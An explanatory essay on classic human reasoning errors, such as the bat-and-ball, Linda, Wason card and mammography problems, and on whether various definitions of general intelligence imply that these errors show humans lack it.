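# Human Reasoning Errors and General Intelligence: Bounded Rationality and the Meaning of Intelligence

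## What errors do people make, and what are they said to show?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains. Humans are the standard example, since one person can learn a second language, repair a bicycle and run a shop. But in experiments since the 1960s, psychologists have found that most people give wrong answers to certain short problems of logic, probability and choice, and that the same wrong answers recur. Some writers conclude that human intelligence is not general, or is general only when people concentrate.

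A reasoning error is an answer or choice that departs from an accepted standard of logic, probability or decision theory (the theory of how to choose, given one's beliefs and goals). Psychologists call these normative standards. The best-known one for beliefs is Bayes' theorem, which specifies how much new evidence should raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis.

The early theorists of probability expected sensible people to follow its rules. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace called it "good sense reduced to a calculus". *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) traces how psychologists came to think otherwise. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues found that people revise their beliefs roughly in proportion to Bayes' theorem, but too cautiously. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded that a person weighing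 evidence is "not Bayesian at all". Their research programme, heuristics and biases, attributed errors to heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that neglect some relevant information and so go wrong in predictable ways.

### Four standard problems

A shop charges $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, so 2x + 100 = 110 and x = 5. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

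The bat-and-ball question is the first of three problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got nothing right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring site, fewer than half had a perfect score. Frederick published results only for the test as a whole. In *Cognitive Reflection Test*, Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015) pooled the answers of 41,004 people and found that 32% got the bat-and-ball question right.

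The bat-and-ball error does not come from difficulty with arithmetic. Frederick's respondents did much better on a problem with the same structure and less convenient numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. That problem has no tempting wrong answer, so people work it out (the bagel costs 12 cents). People who give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem also tend not to notice their mistake. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

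In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a philosophy degree, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

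That answer breaks the conjunction rule, by which two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone. Every bank teller either is active in the movement or is not, so:

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this error because they judge by representativeness, the degree to which Linda resembles the typical member of each group, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Practising physicians made the same error when asked to rank a patient's likely symptoms. An average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more likely than the untypical symptom alone.

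Peter Wason's card task, or selection task, tests logic. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) describes a version in which four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are given the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and must pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

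The right choice is D and 7. Only a card that pairs a D with a number other than 3 would break the rule, and only these two cards could have that pairing. The K is irrelevant. So is the 3, because a D on its back would fit the rule, and the rule doesn't apply to other letters. Wason and Shapiro pooled four experiments with 128 students. Five students chose correctly, 59 chose the two cards named in the rule (here D and 3), and 42 chose only the D card. Later samples did somewhat better. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) found that 19% of selections were correct across 104 experiments with abstract rules, but they counted only the four selections that researchers usually report, so the share among all participants is lower.

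The last of the four is a medical problem, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage adapted from earlier work by David Eddy. Of women aged forty who take part in routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance of one. A woman in this group tests positive. How probable is it that she has cancer? Bayes' theorem divides the share of women who have cancer and test positive by the share who test positive for any reason:

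P(cancer given positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

In this problem, a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive, so about 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have the disease. Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated this chance at between 70% and 80%. Their estimates were close to the test's 80% hit rate, as if the rarity of the disease (the base rate) made no difference. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

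Students outside Britain and the United States make these errors too. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave each of 1,236 students in Nairobi some of the problems. On an abstract card task, 14% of answers were correct. On the mammography problem and a similar one about car accidents, both stated in percentages, 11% of answers came within five percentage points of the Bayesian answer. On the bat and ball problem and one companion question, 39% of answers were correct.

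A fifth kind of failure is impulsive choice, or taking a smaller reward now over a better one later. The fault lies in a preference rather than a calculation. Frederick offered people a hypothetical choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Waiting was equivalent to earning 280% annual interest, but 65% of those with no correct answers on his test took the smaller sum, as did 40% of those with a perfect score.

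### From errors to a verdict on intelligence

The argument that people lack general intelligence has two premises and a conclusion.

1. General intelligence requires sound reasoning across domains.
2. People reason unsoundly, and do so systematically, on simple problems.
3. So people lack general intelligence.

The form is valid because if one thing guarantees a second, the absence of the second rules out the first. A careful person uses this inference when deciding to turn over the 7.

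Researchers have often drawn narrower conclusions of the same kind, about particular abilities. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that 38% of their pooled sample got none of the three test questions right, and wrote that a third of the population "lack reflective, or cognitive, abilities". Tversky and Kahneman compared adults who fail the Linda problem with children who believe that a tall glass holds more water than a short one. They said that the adults reason as if they had not reached "formal operations", the stage in Jean Piaget's theory of child development at which abstract thinking develops. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould took Tversky and Kahneman to have shown that "our minds are not built" to work by the rules of probability. Extending these conclusions to general intelligence also requires the first premise.

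Definitions of intelligence differ on how much sound reasoning that premise demands, and the argument depends on the answer. If a generally intelligent being must never err systematically on any simple problem, the experiments show that people fall short, but the requirement looks far too strict. It would exclude 85% of the Stanford doctoral students in decision science who were tested on the Linda problem, because they got it wrong when the two statements appeared in a longer list, despite having taken several advanced courses in probability. A requirement to reason soundly about most of what one meets is easier to accept, but a handful of puzzles cannot show that people fail it, because the researchers selected the puzzles for their power to mislead. Frederick added his second and third questions because they too produced impulsive wrong answers. Tversky and Kahneman built their problems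 so that judging by resemblance would conflict with the conjunction rule. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage complain more generally that one can always design a text problem that brings out good or bad reasoning. The 85% failure rate on the Linda problem is therefore not an estimate of how often people misjudge probabilities in daily life.

A critic can also attack the second premise by denying that the answers are wrong. People might have understood the question differently from the experimenter, or the experimenter might have applied the wrong standard. After conceding that the conjunction rule was valid, one of Tversky and Kahneman's participants explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." This objection is stronger for some problems than others. It has little force against the bat-and-ball problem, where only one price satisfies both sentences of the question and people readily see why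 once someone explains it.

The experiments do not fully support the premises, because they record people's answers and general intelligence is an ability. The argument therefore has to assume that people who regularly give a wrong answer are unable to give the right one.

### Abilities and answers

Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language. A speaker who means to say "a pack of lies" and says "a lack of pies" still knows English, and she will usually hear the mistake and correct it. Haste or tiredness interfered with her use of that knowledge.

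Some people who answer reasoning problems incorrectly may have the ability to answer them correctly. Frederick found test papers on which people had answered the bat-and-ball problem with 10 cents, then crossed it out and written the correct answer, 5 cents. He never found the reverse. These people were able to solve the problem but nearly gave the wrong answer. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians the conjunction errors they had made, the physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Someone who did not understand the conjunction rule would have had little reason for dismay.

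Gigerenzer and Hoffrage make a related point with an example from arithmetic. A system given Roman numerals to multiply will produce mostly garbage, but this does not show that it cannot multiply, since it may do so perfectly well with Arabic numerals. They believe that percentages cause the same kind of difficulty in the mammography problem. In a later study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave the problem to physicians in two forms. With percentages, 8% came close to the right answer, and with counts of women, 46% did. Changing the content of the card task has a similar effect. Wason and Shapiro replaced the letters and numbers with towns and means of transport ("Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car"), and 10 of 16 students solved it, against 2 of 16 with the abstract cards. Those groups are small, but Enke and colleagues found a gap of similar size with a rule about the legal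 drinking age: 57% correct, against 14%.

A defender of human reason could appeal to competence to excuse any error as a lapse in performance. The excuse is empty without evidence that the same people, or people like them, succeed under some other condition, and that evidence is mixed. More than half of the physicians still missed the answer when they were given counts. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which Krauss reports, success rates on problems of this type were 4% with probabilities and 24% with counts, so about three quarters of participants failed even in the easier form. Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was the valid argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Sixty-five per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing even with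 the valid one in front of them, which is hard to describe as a lapse.

It also matters whether errors are random slips or systematic biases. If people missed the bat-and-ball problem only through carelessness, their wrong answers would be spread over many prices, some too high and some too low. In the Nairobi experiment, about half of all answers to this problem and its companion were exactly the tempting number, 39% were correct, and only roughly one in ten were any other number. People do not always abandon a biased answer on reflection, either. The magazine Nautilus recounts that one of Wason's participants was very unhappy with his choice of cards but told Wason he would make the same choice again.

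Noise cannot explain a systematic error, and Chomsky's example fits such errors less well than it fits occasional slips. But a systematic error does not necessarily show that people lack an ability. Tversky and Kahneman compare these errors to errors in perception. If a picture shows two objects of equal size on the page, and one seems farther away, that one looks larger, even as a shape on the paper. Viewers err in the same direction, including those who could measure the shapes correctly with a ruler.

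A person may have an ability to a limited degree. Someone who can multiply 12 by 15 in her head, but not 4,812 by 7,395, can still multiply, but she runs out of memory and time. Some theorists explain reasoning errors in general by such limits on computation. The test results also look graded. On Frederick's three questions, 33% of people scored zero, 28% one, 23% two and 17% three, with no sharp line between those who reflect and those who do not. On the Linda problem, the failure rate fell from 85% to 56% when Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on, and to 36% among graduate students with several statistics courses who rated the two statements on a scale. "People lack general intelligence" might therefore mean that they have none, which these figures do not support, or that they have less than an ideal reasoner would, which is true of any mind with finite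 resources.

The argument also includes an unstated step from rationality to intelligence. Rationality means forming beliefs that fit one's evidence and making choices that serve one's goals. Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests measure, including the common factor behind scores on different tests. A person can have high cognitive ability and still act irrationally. For example, an accountant who calculates compound interest for clients may still carry an expensive credit-card debt that she could pay off tomorrow. Toplak and colleagues (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, conjecture that intelligence tests do not assess "miserly processing", the tendency to settle for an answer that takes little thought, and that Frederick's test does.

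Frederick classed what his test measures as a cognitive ability, but he described it as "the ability or disposition to reflect". A mistake has different implications depending on which of the two is lacking. If people who answer 10 cents are unable to check their answer, they lack a part of intelligence. If they can check but are not disposed to, the mistake counts against their rationality and doesn't support an argument about what people are able to do.

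## What does it mean to be generally intelligent?

Whether general intelligence requires sound reasoning across domains depends on how one defines it. Psychologists have studied something under that name for more than a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated the term largely without reference to that work. The resulting definitions differ on how much reasoning errors matter, such as answering "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

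### The common factor in test scores

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that a single factor, g, explained these correlations. Psychologists extract g by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the pattern in many scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and short-term memory below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) puts the number of narrow abilities at over 80. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that nearly all major IQ tests now follow the CHC model.

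An IQ score compares a person's test performance with other people's. Test makers set the average at 100, so if everyone became half as good at reasoning overnight, recalibrating the test would bring the average back to 100. IQ scores therefore can't show that people in general lack an ability.

The g factor has the same limitation, because factor analysis works on differences between people. Test designers leave out questions that everybody fails or everybody gets right, since these don't help tell people apart. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) stresses that g describes a population, not an individual. A strong g factor means that people in a group who score well on one test tend to score well on the rest, but a few members could still be narrow specialists.

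Because g is derived from differences between people's test scores, a reasoning error that everyone made would not affect it. Some people do avoid the errors in the standard problems, but whether they also get higher test scores is a separate question. If they do, the errors would help to rank people, but a ranking cannot show that everyone falls short of a standard of correct reasoning.

### A well-educated adult as the standard

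*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the CHC model to divide these into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage.

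Failing Wason's card task would lower a score on this scale only slightly, since deduction is only one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues take their standard from people. Most students fail the abstract card task, so a machine could fail it too and still match a well-educated adult. They assume that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". That is sensible for measuring machines, but it makes the definition useless for deciding whether people have general intelligence, because it takes for granted that they do.

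Adding up the ten scores also hides how they are distributed. A person with amnesia who could not form new long-term memories might still score 90%, though she would struggle to live alone. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* treats general intelligence as adequacy in all the domains together, because an extreme deficiency in one usually impairs a person's overall functioning. On that view, a reasoning error would matter if it came from a deficiency severe enough to hold back everything else, and it is hard to believe that errors on the Linda problem do.

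### Universal intelligence

A definition that doesn't mention humans avoids this circularity. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, its best policy is to guess one head every time, which succeeds half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

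Their formula adds up an agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
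- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

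The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but gives 58 for the fifth. Both answers fit the given numbers, but the test counts 58 as wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

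On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it could learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score. They suggest that people would do well in the simplest environments, but that much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

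A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts with the weights in the formula as its prior probabilities, updates them by Bayes' theorem as observations come in, considers every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, the rest of the calculation would take far too long. Measuring intelligence this way has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the true value can only be approached in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

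This definition is the strictest about reasoning errors, because its ideal agent, AIXI, is a perfect Bayesian, and people who ignore base rates fall short of that. But the measure sets no minimum score for general intelligence, and requiring an agent to match AIXI would rule out everything that could physically exist. (One could instead compare people with the best program that a brain could run, a standard called bounded optimality.) An error also lowers the score only if it reduces the agent's reward, and people who misjudged the Linda problem lost nothing by doing so.

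A good outcome is not always a sign of intelligence either. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You keep the note only if you say yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible person would say yes every time. But in the thirteenth round, unknown to you, the stranger will shoot you if you say yes. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was the action most likely to succeed given what the player knew. The same standard should apply to experiments, where a participant may have answered well given how she understood the question.

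*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. The objection matters here because the formula's weights also determine how much each kind of mistake lowers the score. Someone who handles complicated social situations well but simple abstract games badly would get a low score, but could get a high one with different weights.

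### Learning and adapting

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that measuring performance instead is a mistake, however many tasks are included. Judging this efficiency requires considering how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from what it has met before.

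Chess shows why he separates skill from intelligence. A person who plays well must have learned to, and the ability that let her learn chess would have let her learn many other things. But a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers, in which case its play shows their intelligence.

Chollet also grades systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all. An image classifier that can label new photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally, within one task. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. People go further and take on entirely new kinds of task, which Chollet calls extreme generalisation.

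If intelligence is efficient learning, getting a puzzle wrong the first time is weak evidence that a person lacks it. The better test is how much help she needs to stop making the mistake. For the bat-and-ball problem, a sentence of explanation is usually enough. The Linda problem is more troubling because the Stanford doctoral students who got it wrong had the relevant training and failed to generalise from it. By Chollet's standard, that is a failure of intelligence, though only on one problem.

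*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet designed the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI, his test for machines, to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cautions that a high score may reflect an aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Similarly, people's poor performance on Wason's cards may show only that they have little aptitude for that kind of problem.

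The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI, which never runs out of time or memory, is almost the opposite of such a system. A doctor works under these limits when she has to treat an unconscious patient before the test results arrive. She acts on experience that may not fit the case, and will sometimes be wrong. On Wang's definition, we should expect such mistakes from an intelligent being in her position, and they count against her only if she fails to learn from them.

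Bounded rationality excuses some reasoning errors better than others. The mammography problem is hard to do in one's head, and a physician with a full waiting room has good reason to estimate. The bat-and-ball problem, however, contains all the information needed to solve it, and checking the answer takes a few seconds. A person who gets it wrong had the knowledge and time to get it right, and at most saved a little effort she could have spared.

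### Generality and capability

People often use "general intelligence" to mean two things at once: how wide a range of problems someone can solve, and how hard those problems are. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure the two separately. They begin by giving each task a difficulty, h. Then ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under that curve:

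Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

To measure generality they calculate a second quantity, M, which is larger when the agent's successes lie among the harder tasks. From M they get the spread, S, and generality is one divided by the spread:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1/S

For a given capability, the spread is smallest when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows when the agent fails easy tasks and solves hard ones.

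Suppose Ann and Ben take a test of 100 tasks, spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. At every difficulty, half the tasks are verbal and half are spatial. Ann solves the 50 tasks up to difficulty 5 and none of the harder ones. Ben also solves 50 tasks, but he solves all the verbal ones and none of the spatial ones, regardless of difficulty.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
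| M | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread, S | 0 | 5 |
| Generality, 1/S | infinite (the maximum) | 0.2 |

Their total scores and capabilities are the same, but Ann is as general as an agent can be and Ben is a specialist.

Now suppose that Ann makes reasoning errors and fails a tenth of the tasks with a difficulty below 1. Her capability drops only from 5 to 4.9, but her spread rises from 0 to about 0.94, and her generality falls from infinity to about 1.06. Errors on easy problems reduce generality more than capability. This gives some support to the critics of human intelligence, but Ann is still about five times as general as Ben.

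How much an error counts also depends on what one means by an easy task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow difficulty to be measured either from the problem itself, for instance by the memory or number of steps needed to solve it, or from how others have done on it. The bat-and-ball problem is easy if difficulty is measured by the number of steps, so failing it lowers a person's generality. But only about a third of people get it right, so it is hard when measured by results, and failing it may not lower her generality at all.

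On real data, people scored as fairly but not perfectly general. The scores are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for someone whose success has nothing to do with difficulty. On a maze test, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero because they tended to fail the easier mazes. On a test of completing letter series, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two computer programs built to spot arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed simple ones that followed other patterns, and both programs were less general than most of the people. On another test, however, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. Each test used only one type of task, so the figures do not measure how general people are across the range of things they do.

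### General or universal?

Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that humans are not general intelligences. He proposes that an agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and machines have learned to do things that no unaided human could, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from a photograph of a retina whether its owner smokes.

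He borrows another example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut the optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres into a random but fixed order, the brain would still receive the same information. LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the connections in the visual cortex are largely local and suit an image whose neighbouring points arrive side by side. He offers no data for this thought experiment. Yampolskiy also quotes Chollet on an example that has been tested, route-finding. People are good at finding short routes through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

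LeCun had concluded by 2020 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", only human-level, cat-level or rat-level intelligence. In December 2025 he argued the point in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

A universal intelligence could learn anything that is possible to learn, whereas a general intelligence can learn across a wide range of domains. Yampolskiy's examples show that humans are not universal, which hardly anyone disputes. Chollet had already drawn this distinction in 2019, calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense" because it covers the tasks within human experience. He thought universality an unreasonable goal for AI. The No Free Lunch theorem limits every agent, because no algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over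 all conceivable problems, with every problem equally likely. Yampolskiy thinks that a machine could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a rule for choosing is itself an algorithm. His claim is more defensible when he restricts it to capabilities that some agent can learn efficiently.

Yampolskiy also accepts that an agent can be general within limits, and he describes even animals as general within their own range. He and his critics therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to use the word "general". The drawback of his usage is that if neither people nor Deep Blue is general, the word no longer marks an important difference between them.

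In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept by comparing what humans and other animals can do. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can descend miles underwater, but neither can do what the other does. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper than both by building machines, although their ancestors rarely built anything more complicated than a spear. The chess computer Deep Blue had a much narrower ability and could not even play draughts.

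Yudkowsky and Soares add that generality comes in degrees. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, also worked for chess and Atari video games, which made them more general than Deep Blue's, though they still couldn't fetch milk from a shop. They advise asking how much a mind learns, not how much it knows. They compare two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of Beth's kind of learning, so their defence depends on examples.

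Reasoning errors play no part in Yampolskiy's main argument. His case depends on tasks that people cannot learn, and people can learn to solve the bat-and-ball problem in a minute. Some of the tasks that he and LeCun call impossible are impossible only because people lack the time. A person with enough paper can carry out by hand any procedure that a computer can run. If she had LeCun's scrambled signals as a table of numbers, she could work out which fibres tend to be active together and so belong side by side. But a million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair a second would take her nearly 16,000 years. Yampolskiy suggests counting a task as one that humans cannot learn if it would take a person more than 120 years. That is reasonable for practical purposes, and it means that human intelligence falls short of universal intelligence partly because people lack time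 and memory.

### One scale or many?

The argument from errors treats general intelligence as something that one either has or lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this view and also deny that general intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They understand it as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and a researcher who wants to combine them into one score has to decide how much each should count. Another researcher could choose equally plausible weights and get a very different ranking.

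Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the human pattern of abilities has no special claim to be the standard for general intelligence. Humans learn languages easily and find abstract logic hard, but an intelligence test designed by another species might reverse their importance. They direct this point mainly at critics of AI. Image-recognition programs sometimes make absurd mistakes, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, and some critics conclude that the programs have no real intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Failing at one or a few tasks reveals a blind spot but doesn't affect a mind's other abilities. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has broad abilities.

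Legg and Hutter's formula is still open to the charge of arbitrariness. It weights environments by their complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program, and that length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter say that the difference is small for any reasonable choice of language, but a difference of 10 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. The evidence from human test scores is a better reply to the charge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, but psychologists have been finding positive correlations among test scores since Spearman. A single number therefore carries some information about how people differ, though this doesn't show that the same number could compare a person with a dolphin or a chatbot.

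Their defence of systems that make strange mistakes covers only failures on a small range of tasks, whereas the standard human errors appear in logic, probability and choices about money. The defence would not cover someone who failed at most tasks in all three areas, so it applies to humans only if the problems people get wrong are a small and unusual part of each area.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote a book, *Kluge*, about the flaws of the human mind, but he has also argued for years that machines fall short of it. In an essay in his online newsletter, he reconciles these views by saying that "intelligence is a multidimensional variable". People have shaky memories, weak self-control and limited computing power, and they favour evidence for what they already believe. They are also good at adapting to unusual situations, understanding language and making sense of what they see.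 A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do none of those things. Marcus concludes that neither people nor machines are simply more intelligent. *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-wrote with many others, reports ten separate scores but adds them into a total.

Marcus's answer explains how a mind can be good at some things and poor at others. But it doesn't explain why people count as generally intelligent, since a pocket calculator also has strengths and weaknesses. Explaining that requires showing that people do well, or can learn to do well, on a much wider range of problems than a calculator does.

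## Are the errors really errors?

The argument from errors assumes that people reason unsoundly. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, observe that psychologists usually take the normative standards for reasoning for granted, an assumption that the philosopher Edward Stein called the "Standard Picture". A defender of human reason can ask what justifies those standards, and whether participants understood the questions as the experimenter did.

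### Cohen's argument

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, raised the question of authority in 1981 and concluded that no experiment could show people to be irrational. The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) printed his paper with 29 commentaries, including some by Kahneman, Tversky and Wason. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument before attacking it. It goes roughly as follows:

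1. The evidence for any theory of good reasoning consists of people's intuitions, their immediate and untaught inclinations to judge that a particular inference is right or wrong.
2. A theorist who wants to know how people ought to reason looks for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions. She tolerates a few exceptions, as physicists do with the gas laws.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning looks for the simplest principles that fit the same intuitions.
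4. So the two theories are identical, and the competence of normal people matches the correct standard.
5. So people's mistakes are failures of performance, due to such things as inattention or limited memory.

Many people who first judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller accept the conjunction rule once they see why it holds. Cohen can therefore keep the rule and treat their first answer as a slip. If everyone still gave that answer however long they reflected, he would count that as a reason to revise the rule.

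Stich attacks the assumption that everyone has the same competence. A Korean and a Frenchman know different languages, and people's competence in reasoning might vary as much. If it does, Cohen's method produces many standards, and Cohen needs a way to choose among them. He could say that each person's competence is right for that person, but then a gambler who reflects carefully and still believes that a run of reds makes black more likely would be reasoning well. He could instead make the majority's competence the standard, but Stich replies with the example of regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one. A student who comes top in one exam probably had some luck, so she will probably do a little less well in the next. Most people seem to ignore this when they make predictions, and the fact that most people do so doesn't make the predictions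 any better.

Stich prefers to apply Cohen's method to experts. People who find regression to the mean counterintuitive come to distrust their intuition when they learn that statisticians accept the principle after reflection. Deferring to experts explains how a psychologist can find most people wrong about probability, just as a physicist can find most people wrong about motion. But it requires experts who agree, and statisticians disagree even about what a probability is. Stich's evidence that competences vary is also weaker than he suggests. He infers the variation mainly from experiments like Wason's, but students who chose different cards may have had the same competence and applied it with different care.

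In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Stein argued that someone justifying a standard should also consider philosophical arguments and scientific findings, and give up intuitions that conflict with them. A psychologist who is only describing people's competence has no reason to give up those intuitions. The two theories can therefore start from the same intuitions and end up different, so step 4 does not follow. This objection applies even if everyone has the same competence.

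Stich also discusses an argument he finds in Daniel Dennett's work. On this view, to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, we must assume that they are rational, so a creature that drew irrational inferences would have no beliefs at all. Stich answers that some of Wason's participants understand the task, plainly hold a mistaken belief about which cards they must turn over, and defend it vigorously.

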